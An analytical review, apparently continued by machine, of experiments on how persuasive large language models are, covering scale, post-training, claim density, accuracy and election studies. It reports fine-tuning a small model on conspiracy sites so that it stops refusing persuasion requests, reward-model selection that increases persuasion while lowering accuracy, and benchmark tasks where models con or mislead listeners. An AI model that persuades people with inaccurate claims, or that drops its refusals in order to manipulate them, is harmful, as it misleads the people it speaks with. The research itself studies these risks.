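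In three experiments reported in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) asked 1,010 Americans to play the part of staff handling complaints against financial firms. The complaints had matching facts but differed in clarity, coherence and professionalism, and participants were more likely to offer relief when a complaint was better presented. This is stronger evidence than the model comparison that wording alone can persuade. It doesn't refute the threshold view, though, because on that view, better language should help when a complaint is unclear.

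Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment remains the most direct test of linguistic skill across models of different sizes. It shows that a model needs basic skill to persuade and that the leading models of 2024 already had top scores for it. It is a weaker test of subtler rhetorical skill. A competent student essay and a great speech would both score 3 for task completion, and a readability score based on the length of words and sentences cannot detect a well-chosen example. The persuasion results do test subtler skill indirectly. If Claude 3 Opus had a finer sense of tone and argument than Qwen1.5-7B, any extra persuasion that resulted was too small for the experiment to detect.

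Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that 200-word messages may leave little room for such skill, and a conversation may leave more. Their experiment also dates from spring 2024, so it can't show how persuasive later models are. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models released in late 2025 were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements.

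### How the two studies fit together

Both results can be right, because Anthropic compared model generations and Hackenburg and colleagues compared model sizes. Newer generations usually have better post-training, which can matter more than size. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, describes two versions of one leading model that were the same size but had different post-training. Their persuasiveness differed by more than the institute would expect from a hundredfold increase in pretraining computation. Neither Anthropic nor Hackenburg and colleagues found Claude 3 Opus significantly more or less persuasive than the human writers in their study.

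Post-training can make a model's written messages more persuasive without making the model bigger. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on conspiracy websites, which stopped it from refusing requests to persuade. They then trained it on arguments from Anthropic's 2024 study. In an experiment with 835 Americans, this second stage increased the average change in attitude by 73%.

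The fully trained small model also moved attitudes about three times as far as GPT-4, which did no better than neutral text. This comparison is less reliable than the one between two versions of the same small model. Dalmiere and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance, and GPT-4's result is surprising because GPT-4 Turbo was among the most persuasive models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment.

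*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies of models ranging from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7. The choice of model, on its own, did not significantly affect how persuasive the models were compared with humans, but with only 12 estimates, the analysis could easily have missed a real difference.

Automated tests can cover more models because they largely replace human readers with other models. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) reports nine such tests on 15 models. The more capable models scored higher in most tests of rational persuasion. In most tests of manipulation they did not, partly because they often refused the task. But Anthropic found that models' judgements of persuasiveness matched people's poorly, so these rankings are weak evidence of how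 well the models persuade people.

A decisive experiment would vary the wording and the evidence separately. Researchers would list claims and evidence for each of several dozen issues. Models of different sizes, with the same post-training and perfect task-completion scores, would each turn the list into a message, and checkers would remove any claims or evidence the model had added. Professional writers would write another version from the same list, to show how persuasive excellent prose can make the same material. In a separate comparison, a single model would write from a short list and from a longer, stronger one.

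The experiment would need about 3,500 readers per version to detect a one-point difference between two versions, even if everyone rated the issue beforehand. It would also need many messages, because the effects of individual messages in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment varied by about 3.4 points even after allowing for the model and the issue. A team that can recruit 26,000 people could run an experiment of this size. If the professional version or the largest model's version beat a merely competent one, better language would still be changing minds above the threshold.

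## What makes a model persuasive in conversation

Linguistic skill has more chance to matter in a conversation than in a short message, because a model's replies can address a person's reasons for holding an opinion and offer another argument if the first one fails. The largest experiments on conversational persuasion are in the *Science* paper *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025 and collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people in the United Kingdom. Nineteen models argued for positions on 707 political issues, and the team checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

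Random assignment determined which model each participant talked to, what post-training it had, which strategy its instructions recommended and whether it had information about the participant. The effects of these four factors can therefore be compared in percentage points of opinion change.

### Training computation

The team gave ten open-weight Qwen and Llama models the same post-training, on 100,000 ordinary conversations unrelated to persuasion. Among these ten, each tenfold increase in pretraining computation added 1.8 points to the persuasive effect (95% interval 1.4 to 2.3). Including seven models that their developers had post-trained in their own ways, such as GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3, lowers the estimate to 1.6 points. Among those seven alone, the estimate is 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9, which is too wide to show whether scale helped. These figures are not directly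 comparable with the 2.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters for written messages, because computation also depends on the amount of training data.

The smallest of the ten models moved people by 1.2 points and the largest, Llama 405B, by 8.7. Over that whole range, about a five-thousandfold increase in computation, scale affected persuasion more than anything else in the experiments. But the gains were steepest among the small models. Qwen1.5-7B used 23 times as much computation as the smallest model and was 4.2 points more persuasive. Llama 405B used 217 times as much as Qwen1.5-7B and added only 3.3 points. The evidence for this slowdown is only suggestive, because a flexible curve did not predict the results significantly better than a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A slowdown is what one would expect if the smallest models were still failing at the basic task.

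### Post-training for persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of training models specifically to persuade. In one, they fine-tuned two Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This raised persuasiveness by only 0.3 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

The other way used a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies. The team trained it on 56,283 conversations, with people's opinions recorded before and after, to predict how far a given reply would move the person at that point in the conversation. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. This made the two Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive on average. The 51% increase cited in the paper's abstract is the best case, in which Llama 3.1 8B rose from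 5.9 points to 9.0. That small model, which anyone can download, thus matched OpenAI's GPT-4o, a large commercial model that moved people by 8.6 points in the same experiment without the reward model.

Selecting replies in this way doesn't change the small model, so every reply that participants saw was one it could already write. Its average reply may have become better worded as well as better argued, but its command of English was the same at 5.9 points as at 9.0.

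The result does not quite show that a laptop can match GPT-4o, because the small persuading model relied on a reward model that was a version of GPT-4o. Someone without access to a large model would need a smaller reward model, which might choose less well. However, Hackenburg and colleagues think their method understates how much selection can help, since the reward model chose only among replies written under the same persuasion strategy.

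Commercial models gained much less from the reward model, about 0.6 points on average. The team suggests that these models' replies to the same prompt vary less, which would leave the reward model little to choose between.

### The measured causes on one scale

How much extra scale would equal the gain from post-training? On the estimate for all 17 models, multiplying training computation by *k* adds 1.59 × log₁₀(*k*) points. Post-training added 3.04 points to Llama 3.1 8B, so

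*k* = 10^(3.04 ÷ 1.59) ≈ 82.

The reward model therefore increased persuasiveness about as much as 82 times the training computation would. This estimate is rough because small changes in the slope change the multiple greatly. Across the slope's 95% interval, it ranges from 27 to nearly 700. Two Llama models provide a check. The 405-billion-parameter version took about 50 times as much computation to train as the 8-billion one, and was more persuasive by 3.5 points in the first experiment and by about two in the second. The smaller version with the reward model was more persuasive (9.0 points) than the larger version without it (7.6 points).

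The same conversion works for the other causes.

| Change | Gain in points | Equivalent increase in training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training computation | 1.6 | 10 times |
| Reward model, Llama 3.1 8B | 3.0 | about 80 times |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.6 | about 2.5 times |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, against a basic instruction to persuade | 2.3 | about 28 times |
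| Information about the person | 0.4 | about 2 times |
| Conversation instead of a written message | 2.9 to 3.6 | about 70 to 180 times |

Instructing models to use facts raised their persuasive effect by 27%, from 8.3 points to 10.6. Ten times the computation of a leading model would raise its effect by about 15%. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that near-term gains in persuasiveness will come more from post-training and prompting than from scale. Their conclusion applies to models that are already large, so a campaign choosing between a model with half a billion parameters and one with 70 billion should still take the bigger one.

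Personalization had a surprisingly small effect, given how much people worried about "microtargeting" after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The team tried telling the model the person's initial rating and reasons, training it on conversations that included age, politics and other details, and giving those details to the reward model. No method added more than one point. A model that is good at fitting its words to a listener should do better when it knows who the listener is, so this result is also indirect evidence against the idea that models persuade through fine adjustments of language.

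Models persuaded people more in conversation than with a written message, by 3.6 points for GPT-4.5, as mentioned earlier, and by 2.9 points for GPT-4o. The paper reports the GPT-4o gain as 41%, although 2.9 points on top of the message's 6.1 is about 48%. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect was still present a month later. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found that in the United States neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that such earlier studies were smaller. The two papers disagree about conversation, and the larger experiments are the better evidence. Their results on personalization hardly conflict, since a study would need a very large sample to detect a gain of 0.4 points.

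### Models of similar scale

Comparing models of about the same size shows the effects of post-training more directly. The cleanest comparison is between two versions of Qwen1.5-72B, because both started from the same pretrained model. The version with the researchers' generic post-training shifted people's views by 6.3 points, and the version with the developer's own post-training shifted them by 8.7.

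OpenAI released versions of GPT-4o in August 2024 and March 2025 that outsiders believe are the same size. The March version shifted people's views by 11.8 points and the August version by 8.6. Across all conditions in the third experiment, the gap was 3.5 points. The March version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 (10.5 points) and Grok-3 (9.1), although Grok-3 took an estimated 12 times as much computation to train.

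Commercial post-training doesn't always help, though. In the first experiment, Llama 405B, with only the researchers' generic post-training, did about as well as the August version of GPT-4o, which took a similar amount of computation to train. In the second, the much older GPT-3.5 tied with that same version of GPT-4o at about 8.5 points each, despite using about a fifteenth of the estimated computation. The experiment could have missed a gap of one or two points. Even so, GPT-4o should have won easily if persuasiveness followed general capability.

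Grammar cannot explain gaps of two or three points between these commercial models. Subtler rhetorical skill might, because post-training shapes a model's style as well as its content. Separating the effects of style and content requires examining what the models wrote.

### The number of claims

Each model received one of eight instructions, seven of which drew on theories or examples of political persuasion. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, at 2.3 points above the basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to what other people think made no difference on average. Recasting the issue in terms of the person's moral values did 0.8 points worse than the basic instruction, and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views at length, did 1.5 points worse. A separate check showed that the models mostly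 followed their assigned strategies.

Storytelling and moral recasting had weak results, even though one would expect linguistic skill to help with both. This doesn't prove that such skill is useless, since people may dislike hearing a moving story from a machine, and a human canvasser might do better with the same strategy. Facts don't give every model an advantage either, as later experiments found that an instruction to supply information made some models more persuasive and others less.

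Hackenburg and colleagues propose that claim density explains most of their results. GPT-4o counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, and its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. Across the eight instructions, those that produced more claims were also more persuasive, with each extra claim associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Participants' reports of how much they had learned followed the same pattern, so the result is less likely to depend on how claims are counted.

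The team estimated the average number of claims for every combination of model, post-training, instruction and personalization. This average accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasive effect between these combinations, and for 75% among models with commercial post-training. Because these percentages describe differences between combinations, they don't show how much the number of claims explains why one person changes their mind and another doesn't.

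The results for four commercial models in the third experiment show the strength of the pattern and its exceptions. In each cell, the first figure is for all instructions except the one to use facts, and the second is for that one.

| Model | Claims per conversation | Share of claims rated accurate | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 |
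| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

When told to use facts, every model made far more claims and was more persuasive. But Grok-3 made the most claims and was less persuasive than GPT-4.5 and the March version of GPT-4o under either kind of instruction. Thirty-five claims in a few minutes may be more than anyone can take in, or the claims may have been badly chosen.

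The number of claims also can't fully explain persuasiveness, because the effect per claim varies too much. The reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation for the Llama models. At 0.3 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 points of a 2.3-point gain, so most of the improvement must have come from something else about the selected replies. In the third experiment, the instruction to use facts added about 17 claims to the average conversation. At the same rate, that would raise the effect by 5 points, but it rose by only 2.8.

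When told to use facts, the August version of GPT-4o made 10.9 claims and moved people by 10.4 points. Under other instructions, the March version made 9.4 claims and moved people by 11.8 points. Chance could account for much of this small gap, but better selection of evidence, timing or wording could also have contributed. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the instructions, not the number of claims, and an instruction to use facts may also change a reply's length, tone and apparent confidence.

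The findings on claim density therefore support the threshold view, with a reservation. The biggest known difference between more and less persuasive models of similar scale is how much information they supply, which depends more on knowledge and post-training than on command of language. Rhetorical skill could still explain some of the remaining difference, but these experiments do not show how much.

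### The cost in accuracy

The models' claims were mostly true. A version of GPT-4o that could search the web rated each claim from 0 to 100, and 81% scored above 50, the team's cut-off for accuracy. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with professional fact-checkers' ratings. But the changes that increased persuasion most tended to make the models less accurate.

When the March GPT-4o was told to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5's share fell from 70% to 56% in the second experiment and from 82% to 72% in the third. Because GPT-4.5's accuracy differed so much between the two experiments, only comparisons within an experiment are very informative. The number of claims also rose, so participants saw a larger increase in inaccurate claims than the percentages suggest. The March GPT-4o made roughly two inaccurate claims per conversation under other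 instructions and more than ten when told to use facts.

Post-training also lowered accuracy. The March version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The reward model lowered the accuracy of the Llama models by 2.2 percentage points. Newer models were not reliably more accurate. GPT-4.5's share of inaccurate claims was about 13 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5's.

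Inaccurate claims did not seem to make the models more persuasive. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," said David Rand, one of the researchers, in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. More likely, a model that has to produce many claims quickly runs out of good ones. Telling Llama 405B to use made-up information did not make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. In Anthropic's earlier comparison of written arguments, however, the prompt that allowed invented facts produced the most persuasive arguments.

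More persuasive models are not always less accurate. Among the ten models with the same post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training the Llama models to imitate persuasive conversations made them 4.9 percentage points more accurate and no less persuasive. Models tend to be less accurate when pressed to give more information than they reliably can. A developer could in principle reward accuracy along with persuasion.

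The team also estimated how persuasive a model could be if someone combined all of these methods. They used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations with the most promising combinations of model, instruction, personalization and post-training. These conversations shifted people's views by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The models made an average of 22.5 claims in each of these conversations, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

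### Voters in three countries

Most of the issues in the British experiments were policies on which people had no strong reason to resist changing their minds. Elections are a harder test, because voters already know the candidates and many have chosen a side. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Participants rated their preference between the candidates on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after three rounds of conversation with a chatbot.

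In the United States, people who had talked with a pro-Trump chatbot ended up 2.9 points closer to Trump than people who had talked with a pro-Harris one. The gap was 10.0 points in Canada, where the chatbots supported Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and 9.9 in Poland, where they supported Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki.

These numbers aren't directly comparable to those of Hackenburg and colleagues. They are gaps between two groups that chatbots pushed in opposite directions, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues measured differences from a control group that nobody tried to persuade. If the two chatbots in each country were equally persuasive, each moved people by half the gap, which is about 1.5 points in the United States and about five in the other two countries.

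The American result fits the bottleneck view well. Few people in 2024 lacked an opinion of Donald Trump, so an extra argument could do little. When the same team tested a less familiar question, a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalizing psychedelic drugs, chatbots arguing for and against it produced a gap of 22.7 points among people without extreme views. That comparison included only 193 people, so the exact size is uncertain, but the difference from 2.9 points is too large to be chance. How settled people's opinions are can evidently matter more than which model they talk to.

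In Canada, Lin and colleagues also compared three systems, based on GPT, DeepSeek and Llama models, and found no significant difference in persuasiveness. With 766 people divided among the systems, the study could have missed a difference of several points, so it is only weak evidence that the choice of model matters little.

Persuasion also depends on trust in the source. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that when ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions in conversation, it persuaded people less if they perceived it as politically biased. Greater eloquence might not solve this problem. Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and it is unclear whether the effects would carry over to a real campaign.

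Accuracy also varied between the chatbots here. The pro-Trump chatbot's statements scored about 22 points lower on a 100-point scale than the pro-Harris chatbot's. The chatbots for Poilievre and Nawrocki were also less accurate than their opponents' chatbots, but by smaller margins. The ordinary instructions in all three countries had asked for a "fact-based" approach.

### What happened without facts

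The American experiment provided only correlational evidence about which strategies worked. In the review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025, manuscript version), a referee objected to this and asked for an experiment that assigned strategies at random. The Canadian and Polish experiments did so. Some of the chatbots were told to stay general and avoid specific facts about the candidates' qualifications or policies.

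| Country | Gap with ordinary instructions | Gap without facts | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 10.0 points | 4.2 points | 5.9 points |
| Poland | 9.9 points | 2.2 points | 7.7 points |

Banning the models from using facts removed more than half of their persuasive effect in Canada and more than three quarters in Poland. Removing personalization in Poland reduced the gap by only 1.6 points, which chance could explain. The same models, with the same command of the language, wrote the conversations with and without the ban, so most of the effect seems to come from the facts.

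But the instructions differed in more than whether the chatbot was to use facts. The ordinary ones told it to use compelling arguments, highlight the candidate's achievements and the benefits of their policies, and thoughtfully address concerns and counter the other person's arguments. The instructions for the chatbots without facts left all of that out and kept only the request for analogies and metaphors. In the transcripts, Lin and colleagues found that these chatbots used less evidence, as intended, but also did less to answer objections in advance or to prompt the person to think the matter through.

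Each participant began by naming an issue and explaining why it mattered to them and what they thought of the candidates' positions on it. Someone who writes that Carney's housing plan won't build enough homes expects a reply about housing. A chatbot banned from mentioning specific policies can only reply in general terms, which will seem evasive however well it writes. The ban may have made the chatbots less persuasive partly because it made them poor conversationalists. In that case, the drop in persuasiveness overstates how much the facts themselves persuade people.

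The chatbots barred from using facts also appear to have used some anyway, which would have the opposite effect. The Canadian accuracy analysis covers nearly 3,000 statements from the ordinary chatbots and about 1,500 from the barred ones, with almost equal numbers of participants in the two groups. If the second group still heard half as many checkable statements as the first, a complete ban might have reduced the chatbots' persuasive effect further.

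A cleaner test would keep the instruction to answer every objection and ban only new information, so that the chatbot could still reason from what the person had said. No one has run this test yet, but persuasion rose in the British experiments when the instructions asked for more facts without forbidding anything, so evasiveness is unlikely to explain the whole drop in Canada and Poland. Without facts, the chatbots could still be courteous, fluent and full of analogies. In Canada, that was enough for a gap of about four points between the two sides. In Poland, the remaining gap of two points was too small to distinguish clearly from zero.

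## Whether newer and more capable models persuade more

The experiments in Britain, the United States, Canada and Poland used models released no later than spring 2025. Models have since become much more capable, so if persuasiveness follows general capability, later models should be clearly more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (March 2026), Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and Quan Le concluded that models' recent gains in capability "drive a substantial increase in their political persuasiveness", but the paper's data support a weaker claim.

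### Two experiments with seven models

The first experiment, in August 2025, tested four models: GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, Grok 4 from xAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google. It randomly assigned each of its 12,988 participants to one of two American issues. The chatbots argued either against raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour, or for making illegal immigrants eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. In the median conversation, the participant typed 68 words and the chatbot 614.

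The second experiment, in November 2025, had 6,157 participants. It tested three newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5) and Grok 4 again. This time each chatbot argued against whatever the participant already believed.

Participants gave their final opinions on a five-point scale, but the main results are the percentages of people who ended up on the chatbot's side. An effect of 20 points means that 20 more people in every hundred took that side than in the control group, so these points are not comparable with points on the 0 to 100 scale of the earlier experiments.

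In the first experiment, the chatbots' average effect was 20.3 points on tuition and 13.6 on the minimum wage. Claude had the largest effect on both issues. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average effect of 18.7 points across both issues and both directions of argument, compared with 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok 4.

The differences between audiences were much larger than the differences between those averages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an effect of 31.4 points when it argued for the tuition policy with people who opposed it, but only 7.1 points when it argued against the policy with people who supported it. On either side of either issue, the choice of model made less difference than this 24.3-point gap. This fits the bottleneck view, although the two audiences were different people and the case for one side may be stronger.

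Chen, Kalla and Le compared the chatbots with campaign advertisements. On tuition, a 43-second video had an effect of 13.5 points, and even Grok 4, at 18.8, did better. On the minimum wage, a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the advertisement. The team instead used an effect of 9.7 points from one of its earlier studies, which it adjusted to 5.9 to suit the new participants. The chatbots' effect of 13.6 points was larger than both figures, but the adjustment increased their lead from 3.9 points to 7.7.

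A short video is also a weak baseline for a long chat. A speaker gets through about 100 words in 43 seconds, while the chatbots wrote six times as many, answered objections and had up to 500 seconds. They could have been more persuasive just because they had more time and made more arguments, without arguing any better than the advertisement. The comparison is still useful to a campaign that can get voters to sit through a chat, but it provides little evidence about whether newer models are more skilful.

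### Successive versions from the same company

A better test of progress compares each company's older and newer models when both argued the same side of the same issue. Grok 4 serves as a check because both experiments used it. If xAI left it unchanged in between, any shift in its results must come from chance or from differences between the experiments.

| Older and newer model | Against raising the minimum wage | For the tuition policy |
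|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.9 → 16.2 | 22.4 → 31.4 |
| GPT-4.1 → GPT-5 | 11.7 → 14.0 | 19.0 → 22.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → Gemini 3 | 14.1 → 13.4 | 20.9 → 25.2 |
| Grok 4 → Grok 4 | 12.7 → 10.2 | 18.8 → 19.1 |

The minimum-wage column is the fairer comparison because the audiences were similar. Most participants in both experiments supported the increase beforehand. From the older model to the newer one, Claude's figure rose 0.3 points, GPT's rose 2.3 and Gemini's fell 0.7, each with a margin of error of nearly four points. Averaging in the conversations in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 argued for the increase raises its figure only to 16.7. Gemini 2.5 Flash was not Google's strongest model at the time, which should have made it easier for Gemini 3 to improve on it.

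Grok's effect fell by 2.5 points. If it fell because the second group of participants was harder to persuade, the newer models did better than the uncorrected results suggest. Correcting for this gives gains of 2.8 points for Claude, 4.8 for GPT and 1.8 for Gemini. But Grok's fall could be due to chance, in which case the correction adds an error to all three figures.

The result for Grok is different on the original five-point scale, where its effect on views of the minimum wage rose by 0.10 of a step, from 0.46 to 0.56. The effects of Claude, GPT and Gemini rose by between 0.10 and 0.17 of a step. Both results for Grok can be true because a person who goes from strongly agreeing to agreeing moves one step without changing sides.

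The tuition column gives more support to the view that newer models persuade more. Claude's effect rose by nine points while Grok's barely changed, and Claude also gained far more than Grok on the five-point scale. Chance does not easily explain a difference of that size. However, the chatbots in the first experiment argued for the policy with everyone, including many people who already supported it and could not be won over, while in the second they argued for it only with opponents. That change should produce a larger effect, although Grok's result did not show one.

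The newer models were probably somewhat more persuasive overall, with a clear gain for one company on one issue, but the experiments do not show a substantial increase driven by capability. Neither experiment varied capability while holding post-training fixed, and the models' order of persuasiveness does not follow capability well. xAI reported that Grok 4 scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level knowledge and reasoning, about twice what OpenAI's o3 had scored three months earlier. Yet Grok 4 was the least persuasive model overall in the second experiment. Claude ranked first in both experiments, even though its version changed. The stable order by company suggests that something in each company's post-training matters, such as how its models respond to a person who disagrees.

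### An instruction that helped some models and hurt others

Half of the conversations in each experiment used a basic instruction to persuade. The other half reused, word for word, the instruction that had worked best in the British experiments, which told the model to supply information.

| Model | Basic instruction | Instruction to supply information |
|---|---|---|
| *First experiment* | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
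| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| *Second experiment* | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

In the second experiment, GPT-5 was the most persuasive model with the basic instruction and the least persuasive with the other. Those two results differ by 9.4 points, more than the 6.9 points between the best and worst models' overall averages. The models' ranking by persuasiveness therefore depends on the experimenter's instructions, even though their capability and command of English stay the same.

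It is unclear why the instruction made OpenAI's models less persuasive, since it had made GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 more persuasive in Britain. The British experiments covered hundreds of issues, many of them unfamiliar, and new facts may change people's minds more on those issues than on the minimum wage. OpenAI's later post-training may also have changed how its models follow the instruction. GPT-5 wrote a median of 1,096 words per conversation, about twice as many as Gemini 3 or Grok 4, while the people talking to it typed only 50. They may have been reading more than they wanted to, but the experiment did not test this.

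Chen, Kalla and Le looked for causes in the conversations by having one OpenAI model propose ten persuasion strategies from sample transcripts and another rate 4,790 conversations for how strongly each strategy appeared. Citing sources, evidence and numbers had no measurable association with opinion change. Suggesting an action outside the chat, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest positive association, and GPT-5 did this unusually often under the basic instruction. Rebutting the participant had the strongest negative association.

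Cause and effect may be reversed in these associations. A chatbot may be more likely to suggest a phone call to someone who has begun to agree, and to keep rebutting someone who has not. The finding on evidence is harder to dismiss because it agrees with the randomised comparison of instructions, in which asking for information gave no advantage on average. Claim density may therefore explain less about newer models on familiar issues than it did about older models on a wide range of issues. That weakens one alternative to the linguistic skill explanation, but it isn't evidence for linguistic skill.

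### Comparisons across studies

Another way to compare models is to pool studies that tested each of them against human persuaders. Hölbling and colleagues did this in a December 2025 meta-analysis of 17,422 participants. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between the model's effect and the human's, divided by the typical spread of people's answers. The average was 0.02, so models and people were about equally persuasive.

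Differences between families of models were small and uncertain. Compared with the GPT-4 family, the GPT-3 family scored 0.06 lower and the Claude 3 family 0.10 lower, each give or take about 0.2. If answers on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of about 25 points, 0.2 corresponds to five points, so the analysis could have missed a gap as large as most of those between commercial models in the British experiments.

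The meta-analysis had only five estimates for GPT-3, four for GPT-4 and three for Claude. Every GPT-3 estimate came from single messages and every Claude estimate from conversations, so comparing those two families also compares formats. When Hölbling and colleagues adjusted for format and subject, the order changed, and GPT-3 came out *more* persuasive than GPT-4 by 0.22. They warn that this analysis may be fitting noise, since it estimates six quantities from twelve results. The meta-analysis therefore provides no evidence that newer models persuade better, and hardly any against it.

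### Nine automated tests of the same models

Dementaviciute and colleagues included much newer models in their nine automated tests. The fifteen models ranged from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini wherever a test needed a target to persuade and GPT-4o wherever it needed a judge.

The team compared the rankings using rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests rank the models in the same order, 0 when the two orders are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. They left one test out of most of the analysis because its scores were unstable. Among the other eight, the average rank correlation was 0.25. Correcting for random error in the scores raises this only to 0.29, so such error explains little of the disagreement between tests. Across all nine tests, seven different models came first.

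The team also measured each model's general capability by averaging its scores on two standard tests, one of knowledge and reasoning and one of following instructions. Scores on some persuasion tests tracked this average much more closely than scores on others.

| What the model had to do | Type | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a listener's support for a claim about a social or political issue | Rational | 0.90 |
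| Justify choosing one of two arguments | Rational | 0.65 |
| Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | Rational | 0.63 |
| Rewrite a text to make it more persuasive | Rational | 0.58 |
| Get a listener to say a secret codeword without noticing | Manipulative | 0.58 |
| Talk a reluctant listener into a harmless request | Rational | 0.50 |
| Play a con artist and obtain a donation | Manipulative | −0.04 |
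| Convince a listener of a false claim | Manipulative | −0.57 |

The upper rows give only limited support to the growth view because the capability score measures knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, not linguistic skill. The 0.90 correlation with this score could arise even if all the models wrote equally well, since a model that knows more can offer better arguments.

Moreover, the listener was a model, and Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, show that changing the listener can make up for the whole difference between a leading model and a tiny one. They had models argue for a claim over three rounds and measured how far another model moved on a seven-point scale. When the listener was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the most persuasive speaker, DeepSeek-R1, moved it by 1.27 points. When the listener was a Mistral model of similar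 size, an untrained Llama speaker with only 3 billion parameters moved it by 1.34 points.

Their results also give weaker support than their summary suggests for the claim that persuasiveness improves with model size. Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters moved the same listener by 0.42 and 0.44 points. By contrast, rewarding the 3-billion-parameter model for successful persuasion nearly doubled its effect on that listener, from 0.21 to 0.38.

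Dementaviciute and colleagues repeated two of their tests with a different model, Claude, as the listener and got similar rankings, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.83. The rankings are therefore less likely to depend on one model's quirks, but people might still respond differently.

### Why the tests disagree about the leading models

The little agreement between the tests comes mainly from the weaker models, which rank near the bottom on most tests. Among the ten smaller models, the average rank correlation between tests was 0.35. Among the five leading ones (Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.5), it was 0.00. A test can therefore separate poor persuaders from competent ones without showing which of the strongest models is the most persuasive.

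Part of the reason is that the leading models differ less in capability. The three most capable scored between 90.7% and 91.7% on the knowledge test, while the full set ranged from 29.3% to 91.7%. Such a narrow range in capability cannot produce a consistent ranking, so small differences between the tasks determine which model ranks highest. GPT-4.1 mini may also be so easy to persuade that several strong models persuade it about equally well.

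Refusals account for much of the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five tests of rational persuasion and among the bottom two on all three manipulative ones. It refused to play every game that required it to trick a listener into saying a codeword, and it refused nearly every request to play a con artist. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored a refusal as zero, the same as a failed attempt to persuade. When they left out refusals and empty answers, the average correlation among the eight tests rose from 0.25 to 0.34.

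### Ability hidden by unwillingness

The false-claim test shows most clearly how refusals can hide ability. Each model received 120 questions, each paired with a false answer. For every false answer, it had to write eleven paragraphs of misleading evidence, each using a different strategy. Its score was the share of these 1,320 paragraphs after which the listener gave the false answer.

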